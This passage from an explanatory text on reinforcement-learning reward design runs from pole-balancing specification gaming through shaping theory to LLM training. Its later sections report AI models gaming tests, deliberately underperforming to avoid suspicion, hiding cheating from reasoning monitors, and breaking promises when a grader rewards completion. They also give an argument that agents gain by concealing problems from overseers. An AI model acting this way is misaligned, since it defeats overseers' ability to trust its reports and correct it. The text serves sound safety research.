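In the 1990s researchers made the task harder by putting two poles side by side on one cart, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. A cart can balance both only because poles of different lengths respond differently to the same push. In the hardest version, the controller receives the cart's position and the poles' angles, but no velocities. The usual controller was a neural network with feedback connections, which can store recent readings to work out how fast the poles are moving. An evolutionary search tried many such networks and scored each by how long it kept both poles within 36 degrees of vertical.

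Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, studied the behaviour of earlier networks and concluded that a network could balance a single pole without learning to compute its velocity. For two poles, they introduced a new score meant to force the network to compute velocity. Later papers describe the behaviour this score was supposed to prevent. According to Stanley and Miikkulainen, a network could succeed by shaking the cart rapidly, which kept the poles "wiggling in the air" without letting them fall. Gomez and colleagues also mention solutions that merely swing the poles to and fro.

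A network that shakes the poles still earns a perfect score, because both poles stay up. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a program earns the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted. The program doesn't have to break any rule or intend to cheat. The search keeps whichever networks score highest, and the score is the same for a shaking pole as for a steady one.

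The new score covers up to 1,000 steps and has two parts:

F = 0.1 f₁ + 0.9 f₂

f₁ = t / 1000

f₂ = 0.75 / Σ (|x| + |ẋ| + |θ₁| + |θ̇₁|), or 0 if t is less than 100

Here t is the number of steps before a pole falls, θ₁ is the angle of the long pole, and the sum covers roughly the last 100 steps. The first part rewards lasting longer and the second rewards keeping still. Suppose a steady network and a shaking one both last all 1,000 steps. If the four quantities add up to about 0.02 per step for the steady network, f₂ is 0.375 and the score is 0.44. If they add up to 0.5 for the shaking one, f₂ is 0.015 and the score is 0.11.

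Gomez and colleagues compared the plain score with the new one. A search using either score counted as a success if it found a network that kept both poles up for 100,000 steps.

| Search method | Attempts, plain score | Attempts, new score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 415,209 | 1,232,296 |
| Conventional evolution of whole networks | 76,906 | 87,623 |
| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy | 3,521 | 6,061 |
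| CoSyNE, their own method | 1,249 | 3,416 |

The figures for random guessing are the most informative because guesses don't improve with feedback, so the score can only affect which networks reach the final test. With the new score, only the highest-scoring networks took that test. The tripling suggests that many networks able to keep the poles up for 100,000 steps scored too low to be tested. This would happen if they shook the cart, but we can't confirm that from the numbers alone.

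The new score ignores the movement of the short pole and everything before the last 100 steps or so. A network that drops the short pole after 200 steps, while the cart and the long pole barely move, might average 0.05 per step and score 0.16, more than the shaking network that lasted the whole time. Dürr, Mattiussi and Floreano (2006), in *Neuroevolution with Analog Genetic Encoding*, found that high scores were a poor guide to passing the 100,000-step test. Some of their searches got stuck with high-scoring networks that never passed, while others with fairly low scores soon produced good solutions. They recommended a better score for future experiments.

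It is also debatable whether the change followed Sutton and Barto's rule. An engineer who wants steady poles should reward steadiness, since it is part of the result. But Gruau and colleagues wanted the networks to compute the velocities, which is a method, and they penalised swinging because it let the networks balance the poles without doing so.

### Rewarding progress

Rewarding only the final result can make learning slow, because early attempts usually receive the same reward. In reward shaping, the designer adds rewards for intermediate progress. This helps the agent tell a slightly better push from a slightly worse one, but can also change which policy is best.

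In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal without penalising it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. A designer could easily make a similar mistake with the pole by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever the pole moves closer to vertical. An agent that swings the pole back and forth collects this bonus on about half its steps, while one that holds the pole still gets no bonus.

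Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives its normal reward plus:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. To prove it, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

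[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is zero once an episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are limited in size. The total therefore depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

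The theorem also has a converse. If an added reward doesn't have this form, there are environments in which it makes a worse policy look best. Such an addition can give different totals for two routes between the same states. If the original rewards made the route with the larger addition only slightly worse, the addition would make that route look better. An addition of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would have to know something about that environment to be sure.

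For the pole, a natural potential is Φ = −10|θ|, which is highest when the pole is upright. With γ = 0.99, the extra rewards are:

| Change in the pole's lean | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.10 to 0.08 radians | 0.99 × (−0.8) + 1.0 | +0.208 |
| From 0.08 to 0.10 radians | 0.99 × (−1.0) + 0.8 | −0.190 |
| Stays at 0.10 radians | 0.99 × (−1.0) + 1.0 | +0.010 |

The agent receives a bonus when the pole moves towards vertical and a penalty when it moves away. If the pole swings from 0.10 to 0.08 and back, the discounted total is 0.208 − 0.99 × 0.190, or about 0.020. The agent would receive the same total if the pole stayed at 0.10 for two steps, so it gains nothing by swinging the pole.

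The small bonus for staying at 0.10 only offsets an earlier penalty. An agent that lets an upright pole lean that far first receives a penalty of 0.99, and collecting 0.01 per step forever afterwards is worth exactly 0.99 at that discount factor, so the agent gains nothing by leaning. Because the potential after the episode must be zero, an agent whose pole falls from a lean of 0.2 radians receives an extra +2 on the last step, which cancels the penalties it received while the pole was tipping over.

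Adding −10|θ| at every step, instead of the change in potential, would change the goal. With the usual +1, the reward would be negative whenever the pole leaned more than 0.1 radians. An agent that couldn't yet keep the pole straighter than that would get more reward by letting it fall at once, much as in the 1985 experiment that penalised an upright pole. Even a skilled agent would have less reason to bring a cart that had drifted back to the centre, because doing so requires the pole to lean.

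The most informative potential is the value function of the best policy. With it, the agent only has to choose the push with the highest immediate reward, because the potential already accounts for everything that follows. The critic of 1983 similarly gave the actor r + γp(t) − p(t−1), which is the original reward plus a shaping reward with the critic's own prediction as the potential. The critic learned this potential from experience, whereas in reward shaping a designer supplies it.

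Shaping of this kind also fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge of how to do the task into the agent's starting policy or values. For Q-learning with a table, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting every action value in state s higher by Φ(s). The potential is therefore a first guess that the agent can correct through experience.

Many designers use rewards that lack this guarantee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* traces some well-known faults in shaped rewards to additions that don't come from a potential, and gives methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler additions that can change the best policy. Fivel and colleagues also describe their reward for a centred cart as shaping, but they designed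 it to change the goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers usually find a good reward by trial and error, and some have handed this work to language models, which can write program code from a description in ordinary words. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tested a system of this kind called LEARN-Opt on the cart and pole and four other simulated tasks. It works as follows:

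1. A language model reads a description of the equipment and the objective, and writes eight reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent with each of them and records how the agents behave.
3. Three evaluation programs, which the language model has also written, vote for the best reward function.
4. The language model writes variations on the winner, and the cycle repeats.

The objective for the pole was "Balance a pole on a cart so that the pole stays upright", and the description of the equipment added that upright means an angle of zero. Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole process ten times, mostly with a small, cheap model. They compared it with EUREKA, an earlier system from Nvidia that also receives the simulator's source code and a measure of success chosen by a person.

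They then trained agents with each final reward, using four random seeds that the search hadn't used, and measured the average squared angle of the pole. The last column gives this as a typical lean.

| Reward function | Mean squared angle (rad²) | Typical lean |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | 0.00480 | 4.0° |
| EUREKA, best of ten runs | 0.00452 | 3.9° |
| EUREKA, average run | 0.00502 | 4.1° |
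| LEARN-Opt, best of ten runs | 0.00340 | 3.3° |
| LEARN-Opt, average run | 0.00559 | 4.3° |

The best reward from LEARN-Opt cut the squared angle by 29%, but the average one raised it by 16%. On all five tasks, the average run of either system did worse than the default reward. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that anyone using such a system should run it several times and keep the best result.

Part of the 29% may be luck, because they picked the best of the ten rewards using the same four seeds they used to report its performance. The results of the ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.0012. If those results followed a bell curve, the best of ten would typically be about 0.0037 by chance alone, not far from the 0.0034 they found.

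The comparison also depends on the measure of success, which covers only the pole's angle. A cart that drifted steadily towards the end of the track with its pole upright would score perfectly until it reached the end. Agents that were also rewarded for keeping the cart centred or the motor quiet might well lean the pole more and so score worse. With LEARN-Opt, nobody has to write the reward or choose the measure, but its language model still has to infer everything the description leaves out. Supplying the human measure as well didn't help on this task. The best run was almost unchanged at 0.00338, and the average run got worse, at 0.00688.

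### Whether every goal can be a reward

All these methods assume that some reward expresses what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. They support it mainly with examples, such as a walking robot rewarded in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot that gets +1 for each empty can it collects and penalties for bumping into things or making somebody shout at it.

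Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claimed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce most of the abilities associated with intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for example, would need perception to recognise dirty dishes, memory to know where they belong and language to find out about future messes. No one would have to specify these abilities separately. Silver and colleagues did not claim that an agent would learn them quickly.

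In the two-pole experiments, rewarding a network for a task that requires the velocities can lead it to develop a way of computing them, even though nobody describes how. But networks could also get the reward by shaking the cart, which made the velocities unnecessary, so the search didn't have to produce that ability. A designer who expects a certain ability to emerge therefore has to check that the environment offers no easier way to get the reward.

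*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. This is true whether goals are stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that an agent might produce.

A small example shows why. An agent makes one push in state U and a second in state V, and V is the same whatever the first push was. The designer wants both pushes to go the same way, but doesn't mind which way. Write LL for two pushes to the left, LR for left then right, and so on. Each return is the reward for a push in U plus the discounted reward for a push in V, so:

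return(LL) + return(RR) = return(LR) + return(RL)

The returns of LL and RR add up to the same total as those of LR and RL, because both sums contain the same four rewards. LL and RR therefore can't both have higher returns than LR and RL, whatever numbers the designer chooses. If the state records the first push, the designer can solve this by giving +1 when the second push matches it. Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what the state contains. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient procedures that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does.

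Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They start from a person's preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles between them. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
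- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

With these four conditions, the person's preferences amount to maximising the average of some number u, but u might belong to a whole history and not split into rewards for single steps. A fifth condition, about time, makes the split possible. If the same first step t comes before two different futures A and B, the difference between them must shrink by a factor that depends only on t:

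u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Rearranging the terms gives u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t, then B) − γ(t)u(B). This quantity is the same whatever happens after step t, so it depends only on that step, and it is the reward. The discount factor γ(t) can vary from step to step.

Ordinary requirements for a pole-balancing controller can violate these conditions. Suppose a customer accepts any controller that succeeds in at least 95% of episodes and cares about nothing else. The customer prefers a controller with a 96% success rate to one with a 90% success rate. Now suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether to use the chosen controller or one that always fails. The success rates fall to 48% and 45%. Neither is acceptable, so the customer no longer prefers one to the other, which violates independence.

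Another customer might want smooth motion but refuse any extra risk of a fall to get it. This preference violates continuity, so a reward can only approximate it. With a penalty of 1 for a jerky episode and 1,000 for a fall, the agent will accept up to one extra fall in 1,000 episodes to make the others smooth. Raising the penalty for a fall to a million reduces the risk the agent will accept, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

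## Rewarding outcomes in games and language models

DeepMind developed deep Q-learning for Atari video games, where the state is a picture and few designers could write down a good policy. The program received the screen, a set of joystick moves and the score, and it had to learn a policy itself, as the pole-balancing agent did.

The first version, in 2013, learned seven games. In a second paper, published in *Nature* in 2015, DeepMind used the same network design and settings for 49 games. The program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Its input was the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Using several screens let it tell which way a ball was moving, much as Widrow and Tolat had used two pictures of the pole.

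Games award very different numbers of points, so DeepMind also changed the reward, replacing every gain with +1 and every loss with −1. This let the same settings work for every game, but it gave the agent no reason to prefer a target worth 100 points to one worth 10. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring at all, the program scored nothing. Without a first point, it had no reward to learn from, whereas an agent balancing a pole learns something from every fall.

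AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Unlike the pole-balancing agent, it had the rules of its environment built in, so it could simulate about 1,600 continuations before each move. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That version had started by copying expert players. DeepMind also trained a network only to predict experts' moves, and it played worse than AlphaGo Zero even though it predicted those moves better.

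### A language model in the pole-balancing loop

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to solve mathematics and programming problems from a reward for correct answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover later models), DeepSeek started from its base model V3 and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. The parts of this training correspond to those of the pole task as follows.

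| | Pole | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| State | Four numbers | The question and all the text written so far |
| Action | Push left or right | Add one of about 129,000 tokens |
| Episode | One attempt, up to 500 steps | One answer, up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later |
| Reward | +1 per step | One score at the end of the answer |
| Policy | As few as four weights | A network with 671 billion weights |

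The state has the Markov property exactly, because the text so far is the whole history. The reward has two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests. The format part of the reward requires the model to write its reasoning between two markers before giving the answer. Neither part depends on what the reasoning contains, although the designers did specify a little of the method by requiring the model to reason first.

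DeepSeek trained the model with a policy-gradient method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which clips changes as PPO does but has no critic. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The format reward adds the same amount to every answer's score, so it cancels out. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, much like the learner on the flat-topped hill that Selfridge and colleagues described.

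Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training makes the tokens of both the mistake and the correction more likely. As with Michie's matchboxes, only averaging over many attempts separates the good steps from the bad.

### Methods nobody taught

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek measured progress with the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems out of 30 to 23. The score reached 86.7% when a program chose the model's most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

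The answers also grew longer. The model began to check earlier steps, go back when a line of reasoning failed, and try a second approach. At one point in training, it started to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The reward did not depend directly on any of this. The model found these useful methods without being told about them, just as a pole-balancing agent can learn to return a cart to the centre by first moving it away.

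It is less clear how much of this was new. Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the base model already produced passages of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. They also found a fault in the usual form of GRPO that makes wrong answers longer. The rule divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in it, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.00116 per token if it is 500 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 5,000 tokens long. The growing length of the answers is therefore not by itself evidence that the model had learned to think longer, though this fault does not explain the rise in the score.

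The reward also left out readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on R1-Zero and its successor, reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. A correct answer earned the same reward however readable the reasoning was, just as balancing the pole earns the same reward at the end of the track as at the centre. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning for the model to imitate first, and added a reward for keeping to one language. That extra reward slightly lowered the model's scores, but the designers accepted the loss because they wanted readable reasoning.

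### What the model starts with

Pole-balancing programs can begin with random weights because random pushes keep the pole up for a dozen steps or more, and some attempts last longer than others. A language model that chose tokens at random would almost never produce a correct answer. If the answer needs ten particular tokens, a random choice among 129,000 gets them all right about once in 10^51 attempts. R1-Zero could learn because its base model already solved 15.6% of the contest problems. The base model had learned to do that from text that people wrote, which is learning with a teacher in the first section's terms.

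Some researchers therefore think that this kind of training mostly selects among abilities the base model already has. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning could raise its success rate from 2% to 80% without adding any new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved as many problems or more.

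The test is inconclusive because nobody knows everything in a large model's training text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a network on chains of simple symbol rewrites, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The network went on to solve problems held out of its training, and the researchers could check each rewrite it made. This shows where a method came from much more clearly than any test on a commercial model, although rewriting symbols is very different from doing mathematics in English.

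The starting point also affects the division of labour. Training on human text puts knowledge of how to do a task into the initial policy, as Sutton and Barto advised. It does this on an enormous scale, but nobody selects the knowledge piece by piece, so the initial policy reflects both good proofs and what people have written about shortcuts, examiners and cheating.

### A grader that can be wrong

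A pole-balancing episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical. In simulation, this check has no measurement error. A program that grades code can only run the tests somebody has written, and it rewards any code that passes them, even if the code is wrong.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI documented a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to earn the full reward without doing the task. A program that finishes normally returns the code 0, and the grading system counted a 0 as a sign that the tests had passed. The model learned to write code that quit with a 0 before all the tests had run, and this trick worked across the training environments. The model often described the trick in its written reasoning before using it.

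Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. In METR's standard set-up, that model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model so far. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behaviour as routine in current systems, along with subtler forms such as playing down problems in finished work.

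Tasks without an exact answer need a grader that judges, and usually this is another language model. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They tried two rewards that failed:

- A score for how concerning the investigation's findings were. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings.
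- A reward for correctly reporting a behaviour that the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established.

Training worked better when a judge read two investigations of the same model and chose the better one. Half the training used models with nothing planted in them, so that false alarms were penalized. The trained auditor, a small model, scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, against 68.0 for a much larger model. It also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. As with the second score for two poles, the researchers saw what the first reward produced and wrote down more of what they wanted.

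DeepSeek used only fixed rules to grade R1-Zero, reasoning that the model could exploit a learned grader over a long training run. For R1, it did use a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Penalising the evidence

In the same study, Baker and colleagues tried to stop the cheating by penalising reasoning that revealed it. They had another language model read the reasoning, and they lowered the reward when it found signs of cheating. The model in training kept cheating at a substantial rate but largely stopped writing about it.

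Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, so Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

The policy-gradient rule explains the result without assuming that the model wanted to hide anything. The penalty lowered the return of attempts in which the model took a shortcut and described it. A model can avoid that penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not describing it, and an undescribed shortcut still earns the task reward.

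*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tries a different remedy, called GRAFT. A monitor flags attempts that cheat, as before, but instead of punishing them, the program lets them change only a separate group of weights, which it removes after training. Training then doesn't push the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. In the paper's tests, removing the weights also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. GRAFT has been tried only on small models with simple monitors.

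### Testing what the training has taught

A model that cheats on a faulty test has found a way to earn reward, but the cheating doesn't show whether it learned a narrow habit that happens to work or a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. A habit of skipping difficult tests, for example, would disappear in an environment where tests can't be skipped. Højmark and colleagues call the general tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

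*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. Examples like this are weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognise the stray data as a test and respond to that. The researchers therefore used further training to put the information about what the grader rewards into the model's weights.

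They took two copies of the same model. One trained on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that the grader rewards a certain feature f and that another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy trained on documents with the two preferences exchanged. Neither set described how AI models behave. The measure is:

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

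If the model followed the users' preference, the gap would be negative. Stating both preferences matters because a model that knew only the grader's might reasonably assume that the users shared it.

The main subject was a training run of OpenAI's o3, saved at four stages and without any safety training. On trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a second experiment, on a more important matter, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete the task without it.

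| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents described the company's leadership as the party that wanted honesty in the left column, and as the party that wanted completion in the right column. The late model's honesty thus depended mostly on whether the grader was the party that wanted honesty or the one that wanted completion. Its 87% rate of promise-breaking was close to its rate before it had trained on any documents, so the documents did little to cause the promise-breaking, but they largely stopped it when they described a grader that rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

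To check the method, the researchers applied it to models trained to please one known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap on a style feature rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

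The rise in the o3 results was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. All the tasks involve code or situations close to it, and these versions of o3 lacked the safety training that the company's released models go through. The effect may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable answers, and found no such effect. This was one attempt from a training course, so it can't overturn the o3 result, which rests on 36 retrained copies at each stage. But it is evidence against the idea that any amount of this training, on any model, produces reward-seeking.

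### Why variety might favour seeking reward

If the result differs between models, something in their training must cause the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it against several training pipelines. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

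A simplified calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose a model uses some strategy in a fraction p of its attempts, and the strategy earns Δ more reward than the alternative. With a step size α, an average policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of using it by:

α Δ p (1 − p)

A model is slow to adopt a strategy it seldom tries. With αΔ = 0.1, a trick that the model uses 10% of the time at first takes about 130 updates to reach 50%, while a strategy of studying the grader that starts at 1% takes about 1,080 updates. If all the tasks are of one kind, the trick easily becomes the dominant strategy.

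If the training covers 20 kinds of task and each needs its own trick, each trick gets only one update in 20, so it takes about 2,700 updates in total to reach 50%. Studying the grader works in every task, so it still takes 1,080. The two approaches take equally long when there are about eight kinds of task. If studying the grader starts at 0.1%, that number rises to about 76. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, also found that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates.

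The calculation assumes that the strategies don't compete with one another and that all of them earn equal reward. It also applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the user asked, so variety in the tasks doesn't by itself favour studying the grader over honest work. Studying the grader earns more reward only on tasks where the grader is wrong. On this account, a designer who widens the range of tasks without fixing the graders' faults could make the problem worse.

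### Silver and Sutton against Byrnes

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton made the case for learning from outcomes more generally in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025). They argued that learning from human text is reaching its limits, since a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know. They proposed that future agents learn mainly from their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on real-world measurements such as exam results, energy use or a patient's blood pressure.

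Their best argument is that if a person rewards a plan after reading it, the agent can never learn a plan better than the person can recognise. Basing the reward on the plan's results removes this limit. AlphaGo Zero's record supports this argument, as does that of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs derived from human work, then generated 100 million more by practising against a proof checker.

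Silver and Sutton respond to the worry about badly chosen rewards by arguing that the reward need not be fixed. A user could ask for help getting fitter, and a second network could turn that goal into a reward based on a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user was unhappy with the result, the network would adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of independent learning, and people could correct a bad reward before it did much harm.

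Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied the same month with "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem". He argued that Silver and Sutton had offered no reward he would trust, a problem that matters more as agents become more capable. An agent rewarded for a heart-rate reading gains as much from altering the reading as from improving the user's heart health. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to influence what the user reports.

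Correcting the reward later does not solve this problem, because the agent acts on the reward it has now. Suppose it expects a return of 100 if nobody intervenes. If the user discovers what it is doing and changes the reward, its new behaviour would earn only 40 under the old reward. The agent can therefore gain up to 60 by concealing the problem. A pole-balancing program cannot act on this difference, because nothing it can do affects whether its designer changes the reward, but an agent that deals with people for months could influence that decision. Byrnes added that researchers have put far more effort into learning algorithms than into finding rewards that would make a capable agent care about people.

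The evidence from language models supports part of each case. Rosu and Wang corrected two bad rewards by watching what their auditor did, which is roughly the process Silver and Sutton have in mind. This worked because someone who checked could see the fabricated findings. When Baker and colleagues penalised suspicious reasoning, the written signs of cheating became rare while the cheating went on, so anyone adjusting the reward by those signs would have stopped too early. The disagreement is about whether people will keep noticing such faults in time as agents become more capable. A proof checker is the easiest case for Silver and Sutton because persuasion has no effect on it, but most of the rewards on their list depend on sensors, records or people's reports.
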